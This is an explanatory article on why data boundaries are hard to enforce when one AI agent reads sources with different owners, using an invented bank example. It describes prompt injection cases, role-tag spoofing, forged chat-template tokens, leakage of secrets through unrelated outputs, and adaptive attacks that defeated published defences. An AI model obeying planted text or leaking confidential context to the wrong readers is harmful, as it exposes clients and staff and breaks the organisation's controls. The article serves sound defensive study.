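# Why compliance and security boundaries are hard to enforce when one AI agent reads many data sources

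## Data boundaries, permissions and agents that read many sources

Organisations that hold sensitive information limit what each employee can see. A law firm keeps one client's papers away from the team acting for a rival, and a hospital restricts who may open a patient's record. A boundary is a rule of this kind together with the mechanism that enforces it. It determines which people or systems may use a piece of data, and for what purposes. For decades the mechanism has mostly been ordinary software that checks who is requesting a file, then delivers it or refuses.

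AI agents complicate this arrangement. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can call tools to search a mailbox, open a file or post a message, then read the results and act again. Whatever it reads goes into its context window, the single sequence of tokens (pieces of text) that the model reads when it produces its next output. A file from one department can directly follow a file from another in that sequence, and the software that kept them apart on the server does not operate there.

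An invented bank supplies the running example. Dana works there with Lee, Omar and Priya, and has an assistant, an AI agent that can open whatever Dana can open. Four sources bear on the week's work:

| Source | Who may read it | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover file on a client's planned purchase of a competitor | Dana, Lee | The deal team |
| HR note on an analyst's coming medical leave | Dana, Omar | Human resources |
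| Staff handbook | Dana, Lee, Omar, Priya | The bank |
| Email with an invitation to a conference | Anyone | A stranger outside the bank |

Dana asks the assistant to summarise the week's material and post the summary in a channel that all four colleagues read. Only Dana asked for the summary, but all four are its audience. Lee isn't allowed to read the HR note, Omar isn't allowed to read the takeover file, and Priya isn't allowed to read either. A set-up like this, in which one model handles sources with different owners, readers, purposes or levels of trust, is a multi-context deployment.

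### Who may open a file

Access control decides which people and programs may use which data. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes it as a wall around each protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard requires something the visitor has to match something the guard knows. At the bank, the guard is server software that holds an access control list, which contains two names for the takeover file. If Priya's document viewer requests the file, the server compares her verified identity with the list and refuses.

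Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles. Zhou and Zhang (2026) single out two of them in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, their survey of the same problem for agents. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and, importantly for compliance, leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects that a permission was misused. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If Lee leaves the deal team at noon, a server that still relies on the morning's check will give Lee the takeover file at one o'clock.

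Agents often fall short of least privilege from the start because the available permissions are too coarse. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes an access control framework for agents, describes a browser agent that checks a calendar. Whatever the question, the agent receives the entire web page, including the user's other appointments and any personal details on it.

The component that checks requests is called the reference monitor. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of safeguards, requires that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that no request can bypass it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several American universities, applies the idea to agents. It treats the language model as untrusted, much as an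 operating system treats any program it runs. The model may request an action, and a monitor outside the model permits or rejects it. Hard isolation means that such a mechanism keeps data apart and nothing the model reads or writes can override it.

### Where the data go next

An access check cannot control what a reader does with the data afterward. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a taxpayer who releases income figures to a tax adviser and wants to be sure that the adviser cannot pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They called such control "putting strings on information" and reported that systems offering it were rare and incomplete. One early system, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything that went into a new file and marked the file with the highest level among them.

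NIST draws the same distinction between access control, which concerns who may obtain information, and information flow control, which concerns where information can travel. The difference matters because much access control is discretionary, so people with access may pass the material on as they see fit. Mandatory access control removes that choice, for instance by blocking any transfer to someone at a different classification level. If the bank's system is discretionary, it stops Priya from opening the takeover file but doesn't stop Dana from pasting a page of it into a message to Priya.

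For agents, the second kind of control matters much more. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, still calls access control the primary safeguard because it limits exposure before any leak can occur. But an assistant that summarises documents has to open them. Once it has lawfully done so, restricting what it can open (which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls sandboxing) does not affect how it uses the contents.

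### Boundaries that leave evidence

A bank needs its boundaries to hold, and it needs to be able to show a regulator, a client or a court that they held. This is hard to show because preventing all unauthorised use is what Saltzer and Schroeder call "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, someone has to demonstrate that the designers anticipated every possible threat.

A reference monitor makes the task manageable. If every request for the takeover file passes through one small program, an auditor can read and test that program, then check its log. If someone asks whether Priya opened the file in March, the bank can produce a list of requests and decisions and have good reason to believe the list is complete. NIST similarly asks for systems to identify the source and destination of a data transfer, so that investigators can reconstruct events and attribute violations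 to particular people or organisations. Where a filter inspects data crossing between security domains, NIST also asks for a record of each filtering action and its result.

A model's good behaviour is weaker evidence. If the assistant did not disclose the HR note in a thousand test runs, that is useful to know, but it only describes those thousand inputs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. A monitor that correctly refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised requests leaves one per cent for an attacker to find and exploit. So a bank whose assistant disclosed nothing all year could still be unable to demonstrate that nothing was disclosed.

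### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the simple pattern that agents generally follow, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) details how OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, implements it. The pattern applies to Dana's request as follows.

1. A system message from the developer opens the history. It describes the assistant's job and the house rules. Dana's request follows as a user message.
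2. The software around the model sends both messages to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model produces tokens as it always does. This time they form a tool call, a structured request to open the takeover file.
3. The model cannot open anything itself. The surrounding software decides whether to carry out the call, the document server finds Dana on the access control list, and the software appends the text of the file to the history as a tool result.
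4. The software sends the whole history back to the model. The model requests the HR note, then the handbook, then the email, and each round ends with another tool result at the bottom of the history.
5. The model now produces a call to the posting tool, with the finished summary as its argument. The software posts it.
6. On the next round the model produces an ordinary message, such as "Posted", with no tool call in it. The loop stops there.

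Step 3 is the natural place for a reference monitor because that is where a request becomes an action, but not every agent has one there for every tool. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only its built-in command-line tool, while tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits. By the standard of complete mediation, this leaves a gap, or at least relies on separate checks of unknown quality.

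Step 4 matters most for data boundaries. Before each query, the software writes out the whole conversation as one continuous prompt. In Codex, the model's server keeps no conversation between requests, so the agent resends everything each time, and each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, the last request contains *nk* tokens and the whole run sends *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. Twenty steps of 2,000 tokens make a final prompt of 40,000 tokens and a total of 420,000. Providers avoid repeating computation on the unchanged prefix, but the early text remains part of the input. The takeover file that the assistant opened first is therefore still in the prompt when it writes the post, and so are the HR note and the stranger's email.

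In Costa and colleagues' description, each message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool) that records what kind of party produced it, but not who may read it. The access control lists, which do record that, stay on the servers. Dana's four sources all arrive as tool results, so the model can't use the role to tell the takeover file from the handbook.

### Text that acts as an instruction

A language model may act on what it reads in the email, even though the sender has no authority at the bank. This is a risk even if the email contains nothing secret. Prompt injection is text in a source that a model follows as an instruction, even though the text's author has no authority to instruct it.

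In a harmless demonstration, Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a request to a LinkedIn profile for any language model reading it to include a flan recipe in its message. NDTV reported that Mattis then received a recruiter's message containing a job opportunity and a full recipe for flan. Mattis had no access to the recruiter's software. The software read the request along with the rest of the candidate's information, and the model treated it as part of its task.

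David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to current language models, which enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Databases can have a similar weakness, but programmers can close it by passing user input through a channel that the database engine never interprets as a command. Language models have no equivalent channel because of how they process text.

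Telling the assistant to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would not work either. The staff handbook may say that channel posts must stay under 200 words, and Dana would want the assistant to comply. Christodorescu and colleagues make this point with a browser agent that is asked to summarise an issue on the software-development site GitLab, finds that it depends on another issue, and decides to summarise both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and the scope of the change it causes. Zhou and Zhang base the distinction on authority. A trusted directory may supply the address of a recipient the user has already approved, but an instruction in a retrieved document to copy in a second recipient would cause a disclosure that nobody approved.

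### From several programs to one reader

Without the assistant, Dana would use four programs: a document room for the takeover file, the HR system, the intranet and a mail client. Programs like these do fixed jobs, so their developers can say in advance what access each job requires. The platforms they run on also limit access. Android keeps third-party apps out of parts of the file system that belong to other apps, and a browser's same-origin policy limits what page data a third-party script can read. If the HR system has no code that posts to the team channel, the HR note can't reach Priya automatically.

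Dana can still move the information by reading the HR note, switching windows and typing. Separate applications never made that impossible, and organisations relied on training, contracts and the prospect of dismissal to make it rare. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed for this when they listed contracts, ignorance and barbed wire among the possible substitutes for a technical control. The note's protection always depended partly on Dana's judgement about what to repeat and to whom.

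The assistant takes over that part. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that older systems place checks between layers, but agents lack those layers and go straight from a plain-language request to tool calls. Suppose the post includes the sentence "The deal team will be an analyst short when the purchase closes in March." Lee is allowed to know about the closing date, and Omar is allowed to know about the leave. Priya is allowed to know neither, and Dana is the only one of the four allowed to know both. The sentence copies no line from either document, so a search for matching text would probably miss it. The disclosure also needed no attacker, because the stranger's email played no part.

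Every permission check in that run gave the correct result. Dana may open each of the four sources and post in the channel, but no check compared the content of the post with the list of people who would read it. Zhou and Zhang state as a general rule that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. They also describe how a restriction can be dropped between approval and delivery. A user approves sending one particular summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail without restricting the content or recipient. The mail service validates the credential and would deliver any message to any recipient.

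A capable model might well omit the analyst's leave from the post. The HR note would then have stayed within its boundary because of what the model happened to write in that run, and the bank has no mechanism outside the model that would have blocked a post mentioning the leave.

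## How text from different sources mixes inside the model

All four of Dana's sources are in the prompt when the assistant writes the summary. Only the arithmetic that produces the text could keep them apart at that stage, because no other component is involved. This separation can fail in two ways: the HR note may affect what Priya reads, which breaches confidentiality, or the stranger's email may affect what the assistant does, which breaches integrity. A fix for one may not fix the other, so they need separate treatment.

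### Tokens and embeddings

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens and looks up each one in a table. Each token's entry, called its embedding, is a list of numbers (typically thousands) that the model can compute with. The software uses the same table for the whole prompt, so the token "leave" gets the same embedding in the HR note as in the handbook's chapter on holidays. The table doesn't record who wrote the text or who is allowed to read it.

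*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compares the vocabulary of system prompts from four public collections with that of 50,000 user messages, using the tokenizers of three model families. Between 61.5 and 82.3 per cent of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the user messages. This overlap is expected because both are mostly everyday language, but it means that a token alone can't show where it came from.

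Models also encode each token's position in the sequence, but that doesn't identify who wrote it. The handbook might come third in Monday's prompt and first in Tuesday's.

### One sum over every position

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the list of numbers at every position, known as the hidden state, and attention is the step that brings in information from other positions. Pant and colleagues write out this step for a position that influences the model's decisions, such as the one where the next token is due, and split it by the origin of the text. For one layer, and with some indices dropped, the sum is:

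z = Σ (j ∈ T) αⱼ W hⱼ + Σ (j ∈ U) αⱼ W hⱼ

- *z* is the result, a list of numbers that the rest of the model works from.
- *j* runs over the positions in the prompt. *T* is the set of positions that hold trusted text and *U* the set that hold untrusted text. At the bank, the system message and Dana's request would belong to *T* and the stranger's email to *U*.
- *hⱼ* is the hidden state at position *j*, as the layer below left it.
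- *W* is a table of numbers, fixed in training and the same for every position, that converts a hidden state into a contribution to the sum.
- *αⱼ* is the attention weight, which sets how much position *j* contributes. The weights are positive and add up to one.

The model computes a single total, and only the person analysing the model splits it into trusted and untrusted parts. Suppose hidden states were single numbers, and the trusted text had a weight of 0.6 and a value of 5 while the untrusted text had a weight of 0.4 and a value of −2. The total would be 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with values of 3 and −1 also give 2.2, so nobody could recover the parts from the total. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and a good deal of information about where the text came from usually survives in them. But whether it survives, and whether the model uses it, depends on training.

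The same algebra applies to confidentiality. In Priya's case, *T* would be the text she may read and *U* the text she may not.

The mixing also compounds from layer to layer. In the usual chat model, each position draws on itself and everything before it. The HR note comes after the takeover file in Dana's prompt, so after one layer the hidden states at the HR note's positions already contain some information from the takeover file. If an analyst split the sum by document at the tenth layer, the part labelled "HR note" would include some of the client's plans. The hidden states for the system message at the top contain nothing from later text, but this helps little because the assistant writes its summary at the bottom, where the hidden states draw on every source.

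In exact arithmetic, the standard formula never gives a forbidden document zero weight, because it takes an exponential of a score for each position and divides by the total. Pant and colleagues also point out that a model whose outputs gave no weight to the untrusted text could not respond to it at all. Dana asked for a summary of these documents, so the assistant has to use them.

### Whether the HR note changes what Priya sees

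The strictest definition of confidentiality in common use comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They described a computer system as a machine that takes commands from users and returns outputs. One group of users is noninterfering with another if what it does "has no effect on what the second group of users can see". In symbols, group *G* does not interfere with group *G′* if

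out(w, u) = out(p(w), u)

for every sequence of commands *w* and every user *u* in *G′*. Here *out*(*w*, *u*) is what *u* sees after the machine has carried out *w*, and *p*(*w*) is the same sequence with all of *G*'s commands deleted. The definition thus compares two histories, one with the secret activity and one without, and requires that *u* cannot tell them apart. It covers the existence of data as well as the contents. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that did not exist at the start. If other people's commands on the file may not interfere with a user, the system must always tell that user that there is no such file, whatever the others have since written in it.

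In the bank example, Priya should see the same post whether or not the run includes the HR note, with everything else identical. Goguen and Meseguer's machines were deterministic, but language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the natural adaptation is to require that every possible post has the same probability with and without the note. This requirement is so strict that ending the post with "one item omitted for confidentiality" when the note is present would violate it.

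An output computed from all positions has no such guarantee. If someone deletes the HR note, its terms drop out of the sum, and the weights on everything else change because they must still add up to one. The probabilities would be exactly equal only if all these changes cancelled by the final layer, and a guarantee would require this for every HR note anyone might write. Training can make the difference very small, and in a particular run the two posts may well be identical. But no component enforces the equality, and the bank can't test every possible note. The bank could get the guarantee for a given run by leaving the note out of the prompt.

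Goguen and Meseguer also objected to the then-common practice of exempting certain "trusted processes" from the security policy. They thought it needlessly dangerous to let any subsystem perform arbitrary actions, and wanted precise rules for how each one interacts with the rest of the system. An assistant that may read whatever Dana can read and post wherever Dana can post is much like those trusted processes.

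### Measuring the trace of a secret

A model's output depends on hidden text strongly enough to measure. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN into the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with an instruction not to reveal it, and asked the model for ten random even numbers. An observer with a copy of the model can insert each possible PIN into the prompt, calculate how likely the model would have been to produce the list that appeared, and guess the PIN that makes the list most likely.

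With four possible PINs and a fifth case with no PIN, the researchers could identify the right case from a single list in 77.2 per cent of 250 trials, against 20 per cent by chance. Accuracy stayed above 73 per cent after they excluded every list that contained the PIN or anything close to it. With about 20 such lists per PIN, they recovered 24 of 50 unknown PINs exactly, out of 10,000 possibilities. When they asked for integers from 1 to 10 instead, the lists hardly varied and accuracy fell to chance, so the trace appears only when the output has some freedom to vary.

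Priya does not have a copy of the bank's model, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that scoring with a different model worked much less well. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, showed that an attacker does not need a copy. In April 2026 they tested eight commercial models through their ordinary interfaces, and trained a separate small model to guess the secret number from the text of harmless replies. All eight models refused every direct request for the secret, but the small model still recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82 per cent of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. These are best-case results, because the researchers chose the prompts and guessing methods that worked best on each model.

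Their explanation is that the models overcorrected when told to keep a secret. A model protecting the number 47 avoids it when asked for random two-digit numbers, and after enough numbers the gap is noticeable. This fits the finding that more emphatic instructions could make things worse. On Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy per digit rose from 5.4 per cent under a terse instruction to 64.3 per cent under a long confidentiality policy (chance is 10 per cent). *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a study of models writing on unrelated topics, reports something similar for prose. Many leading models gave away more than 20 per cent of their secret words through themes and word choice. When told to avoid anything associated with the secret, most models steered so far away from it that the avoidance became a clue.

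The results have limits that matter for the bank. In Fairoze and colleagues' tests, two of the eight models revealed nothing measurable about secrets of four digits or more. Guesses about other numbers in the same context, which nobody had told the model to protect, were no better than chance. Open-ended prompts leaked almost nothing about the digits. The researchers did better than chance at detecting whether the context contained a personal fact, such as a health condition, but they tested this on one model and one user profile.

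Priya is therefore unlikely to work out from the style of a summary that the analyst took medical leave. A far more ordinary risk is that a summary simply mentions the leave. The experiments matter more for what the bank can prove. Even if no post all year contained anything from an HR note, the bank could not conclude that the notes had no effect on the posts.

### Role tags

To protect integrity, the model has to identify the source of each message. The software around the model writes out the conversation in a fixed format called the chat template. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern templates separate messages with special tokens that cannot occur inside a message. If the stranger types the same characters into an email, the tokenizer turns them into ordinary tokens. A word naming the role, such as "user" or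 "tool", follows the special token that opens each message.

In principle, this lets the model identify who sent what. It only has to look back to the most recent special token and read the role next to it. Edelman and colleagues note that two layers of attention are enough to do this.

Nothing in the model enforces the authority of a role tag. By contrast, when an operating system marks a region of memory as data, the processor will not run anything stored there as a program. A role tag is another token with its own embedding, and it contributes to the same sum as the rest of the prompt. Developers train models to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy. Trained models often follow this ordering, but only as a learned tendency, which can depend on cues other than the tag.

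Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models to identify these cues. They built role probes, simple classifiers that estimate the probability of each role from the hidden state at one token. Real user messages have user tags and also sound like users, so a probe trained on real conversations could learn either cue. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web and reference text for each model and wrapped every passage in the tags of each of five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output. Because the wording was the same under all five, the probe could distinguish the roles only by the effect of the tags. The training data also excluded the tags' own hidden states.

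They then applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The conversation included the model's private reasoning, and the table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to "reasoning" for the tokens in that reasoning.

| Tags around the conversation | Probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
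| Everything tagged as a user message | 85% |

Removing the tags or replacing them with wrong ones made almost no difference. The style of the text alone produced the internal signal that the tags were supposed to produce. Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four open models with 200 real conversations, this time putting tool tags around text that users had written. The probes still gave it a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being user text, and at most a 20 per cent probability of being tool output. Dana's assistant is in this situation whenever a tool returns an email that reads like a request from Dana.

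In 1,000 trials designed to connect the probe readings with behaviour, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to send out a file of credentials. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied, which changed how strongly the probe rated the command as coming from the user. The agent obeyed in 2 per cent of the trials with the lowest ratings and 70 per cent of those with the highest.

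The probe ratings might not explain why some framings succeed, since those framings could be more persuasive for an unrelated reason and also score high on the probe. That is less likely because the ratings still predicted success after Ye and colleagues controlled for the role each framing claimed. In a separate, more direct test, they had another model reword planted passages that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the style. Average success fell from 61 to 10 per cent. However, all 1,000 agent trials used gpt-oss-20b, so the figures of 2 and 70 per cent describe one fairly small model.

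Edelman and colleagues tested larger and newer models, comparing how often each carried out a questionable task when the user asked for it and when text in a tool result was made to look like the user's request. The rates were about the same for Claude Opus 5 (28.6 per cent for real requests and 29.7 for fake ones) and GPT-5.4 (49.8 and 47.8). Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted somewhat better, carrying out the task for fake requests at roughly two thirds of the rate for real ones. The test favoured attackers because it let them insert any characters into the tool result, and a well-built tool might filter some of these out.

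They also explain the cause slightly differently from Ye and colleagues, finding that models rely on formatting as well as style, in proportions that vary by model. In ordinary training data, the style and formatting nearly always match the true role, so a model can do very well in training with an unreliable cue. Nothing in training requires it to learn the exact method of looking back for the special token.

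The hierarchy is also weak when nobody is attacking. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models with conflicting instructions, varying the role and position of the same sentence. An instruction placed first, in the system message, lost most conflicts with a later message in the Qwen models but won most of them in gpt-oss. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the first line won 72 to 95 per cent of the time in every model, a preference that has little to do with authority. By a keyword count, the models pointed out the conflict in under 3 per cent of replies to pairs of instructions. If the bank's system message forbids posts about personnel and a retrieved document asks for a full staffing update, the outcome may depend on the model family and the order of the text, and Dana probably won't be told about the conflict.

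### Why databases could fix this

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre contrasts prompts with databases, which have a separate channel for user input to stop SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in a visitor's input, the database may execute any SQL that the input contains. With a parameterised query, the program instead sends the command with an empty slot for the input. The database works out the command's structure from that text alone, then treats whatever arrives for the slot as a value.

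A prompt has no such slot. The model predicts each token from the entire text so far, including Dana's request and the email, rather than first turning the request into a fixed command and then fetching the email as a value for it. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can put quotation marks or XML tags around the email, which David C recommends because it makes attacks harder, but these marks are also text that the model has to interpret.

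It is also not obvious what a slot would look like in an AI assistant. A database can store a name without interpreting it, but an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it, and that is how an instruction in the email would take effect. A developer could safely pass the email through unread, as a sealed attachment, but the assistant could then forward it but not summarise it.

In David C's expert judgement, prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, though the article does not prove this. It recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy security flaw, in which a privileged program misuses its privileges on someone else's behalf. It also recommends limiting the damage the model can do, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

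### The inseparability theorem

Pant and colleagues attempt a proof. They focus on decisions that carry authority: whether to refuse, call a tool, route a request or write to memory. A model should be able to refuse a harmful request, so untrusted text may affect these decisions through its meaning, but not through differences in encoding alone. They call this property semantic-faithful control. An assistant violates it if it ignores a stranger's email in plain English but calls a tool when the same email has meaningless characters added at the end.

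The proof begins with the problem of telling trusted from untrusted text by looking at a hidden state. Hidden states from trusted text follow one probability distribution and those from untrusted text another. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of hidden states. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. When both origins are equally common, the lowest error rate that any method can achieve is

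error = ½(1 − TV)

The best method picks the more likely origin for each token, so it errs only where the distributions overlap. Its error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where 1 − TV is the size of the overlap and the ½ comes from the equal odds. If TV is 0.98, the error rate is ½ × 0.02 = 0.01, or 1 per cent. In a prompt of 40,000 tokens, half of them trusted, this would mean about 400 misclassified tokens on average. A method that uses whole passages should do better, because neighbouring tokens usually share an origin. However, an attacker can choose text that falls in the overlap, so the average can understate the risk.

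The proof then uses the attention sum, in which untrusted positions have positive weight at the places where the model computes its decisions, so untrusted text enters those computations. Finally, one meaning can be encoded in unlimited ways, but developers can train and test on only finitely many. Good behaviour on those does not establish good behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working solely inside the shared computation can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

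Embeddings of trusted and untrusted text overlap because the two share a vocabulary, but overlap in the hidden states of later layers, where the model makes its decisions, is an assumption. Pant and colleagues defend it by arguing that a model with fully separated representations could not process user input in the same space as instructions, which doesn't follow. Suppose one of the thousands of numbers in each hidden state were always +1 for trusted text and −1 for untrusted text. TV would be 1 and the error zero, while all the other numbers remained free to represent the content. The look-back method that Edelman and colleagues describe could compute such a number. Pant and colleagues also say that outsiders can forge the markers between messages, which is true of markers made of ordinary text but not of properly reserved special tokens.

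The assumption is therefore better understood as a claim about the models that training produces. The role-confusion experiments fit it but don't show that every future model must have the same weakness. Pant and colleagues' own measurement is less convincing. They compared hidden states for 300 system prompts and 300 user messages in Llama 3.1 8B, using maximum mean discrepancy. It rose from 0.61 at the bottom layer to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at the top. They take these values as evidence that the two groups overlap at every layer. But this statistic can't replace TV in the formula, because two distributions can lie close together, and so have a small discrepancy, without overlapping. System prompts and user messages also differ in subject matter, so some of the measured difference may be unrelated to their origin.

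The last step of the proof also has a gap, because it moves from "nobody has certified the model on this encoding" to "the model fails on this encoding". A model that refused every request would satisfy semantic-faithful control perfectly, even though untrusted text would still enter its computations and nobody would have tested every encoding. The argument supports only the claim that training and testing cannot provide a guarantee by themselves. This is weaker than "impossible" suggests, but it is what an auditor would care about.

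*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a related result for a different kind of defence, a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. No such wrapper can simultaneously be continuous (treating similar prompts similarly), leave safe prompts unchanged and remove every unsafe one. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected, with no gaps. It does not apply to a filter that switches abruptly from accepting to rejecting, because such a filter is not continuous.

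Pant and colleagues state which designs their theorem does not cover. In typed attention, the architecture blocks attention from untrusted positions into protected computations. With separate encoders, trusted and untrusted text go through different networks that meet only at a restricted interface. Researchers have started to build separation of this general kind into models. For example, *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) aims to make it algebraically impossible for low-trust tokens to influence high-trust computation. The theorem also does not cover an external policy engine, such as a reference monitor. Any of these designs could still have security flaws of its own.

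The theorem also covers control, not secrecy. With a sound policy engine, the bank could prevent any stranger's email from causing a payment or a post, because the decision would no longer depend on the model's hidden states. But Dana's summary would still come from a sum that includes the HR note, so the engine would also need a way to decide whether Priya may read the summary.

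## Training and redesigning models to keep sources apart

Since 2024, researchers have tried to stop language models from obeying text they should only read by changing the prompt, the training, the tokens, the embeddings and the attention step. Almost all of this work protects integrity, so it might stop the stranger's email from directing Dana's assistant. It does little to keep Priya from seeing the HR note, because it sorts text by whether the model should obey it, without accounting for who may read the result.

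### Marking the text

The earliest fixes left the model unchanged and marked the untrusted text in the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several ways to mark it. With delimiting, the software puts a symbol before and after a document and tells the model never to obey anything between them. With datamarking, it repeats a special symbol throughout the document instead of only at the edges. The software can also encode the whole document, for instance in Base64, for the model to decode.

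In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers tested a version that inserts a control token into emails every eight characters. They found that the insertions made attacks less likely to succeed, mainly because they had the unexpected effect of splitting the attacker's words into unusual tokens, which the model was less likely to interpret as a command. The model could still summarise the email fairly well, but the protection depended on how particular words break into tokens, so the researchers expected it to work poorly in some languages.

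### Training a hierarchy

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed training models on the instruction hierarchy. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both implement it.

Two related methods train open models to ignore injected instructions. StruQ takes a set of ordinary requests, adds injected instructions to half of them and trains the model to answer as it would have without the injection. SecAlign, as described in *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses pairs of answers, one that carries out the user's request and one that carries out the injected instruction. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

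Chen and colleagues wanted similar protection without retraining the model. They added five tokens to the vocabulary and trained only their embeddings, about 20,000 numbers. A developer puts these "defensive tokens" at the start of a prompt that includes untrusted text, and leaves them out when security matters less.

On a test with more than 31,000 samples, hand-written injections succeeded 0.24 per cent of the time against models using the tokens, averaged over four small open models. Retrained models did about equally well, while methods that only changed the wording of the prompt let through more than 11 per cent. Chen and colleagues then tried a stronger attack that uses the model's internal numbers to search for effective text. It succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time without the tokens and 48.8 per cent with them. The tokens still helped, but a bank that had seen only the 0.24 per cent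 figure would have badly overestimated its protection.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested whether this problem was general. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, each with a method chosen to suit it. Ten of the defences target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules.

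Their automated attacks all run in a loop in which a program proposes candidate texts, scores how close each one comes to working, and uses the best to produce the next batch. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark text by origin, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
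| RPO | Add an optimised safety prompt | 96–98% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model to ignore injections | 96% |
| StruQ | Train the model to ignore injections | Every case tested |
| Circuit Breakers | Train the model against known jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen the text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screen the text with a separate detector | 71% |
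| Data Sentinel | Check whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Run the agent twice and compare its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1 per cent of cases against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported rate against MetaSecAlign was 2 per cent. Reported rates for most of the other defences were also near zero.

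Nasr and colleagues blame the way researchers had been testing defences. A fixed benchmark contains attacks that worked on earlier models, and many defences use such attacks in their design or training, so a good score may show only that the defence recognises those examples. Real attackers write new text and can tailor it to the defence. Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful action as a routine step in the user's own task, which a detector can't block without also blocking a lot of ordinary office prose.

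The results don't show what resources these attacks would need in practice. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, and some attacks on detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which the stranger who emails Dana doesn't get. But people in the competition often had only limited feedback, and collectively they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

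Tests with fixed attacks were still misleading a year later. Shilov and colleagues found that the standard attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark of poisoned tool results, succeeded 0 per cent of the time against gpt-oss-20b with no added defence, while attacks from a model trained to generate them succeeded 97 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, the rates were 0 and 36 per cent.

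### Forged role markers

The special tokens in a chat template are useful only if a stranger can't create one by typing its characters into an email. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that common software for running open models converts the characters of a role marker into the real reserved token when they appear inside a tool result.

The fix is to make the tokenizer encode those characters as ordinary tokens. This leaves the text unchanged, so an audit log that stores only text will look the same with or without the fix.

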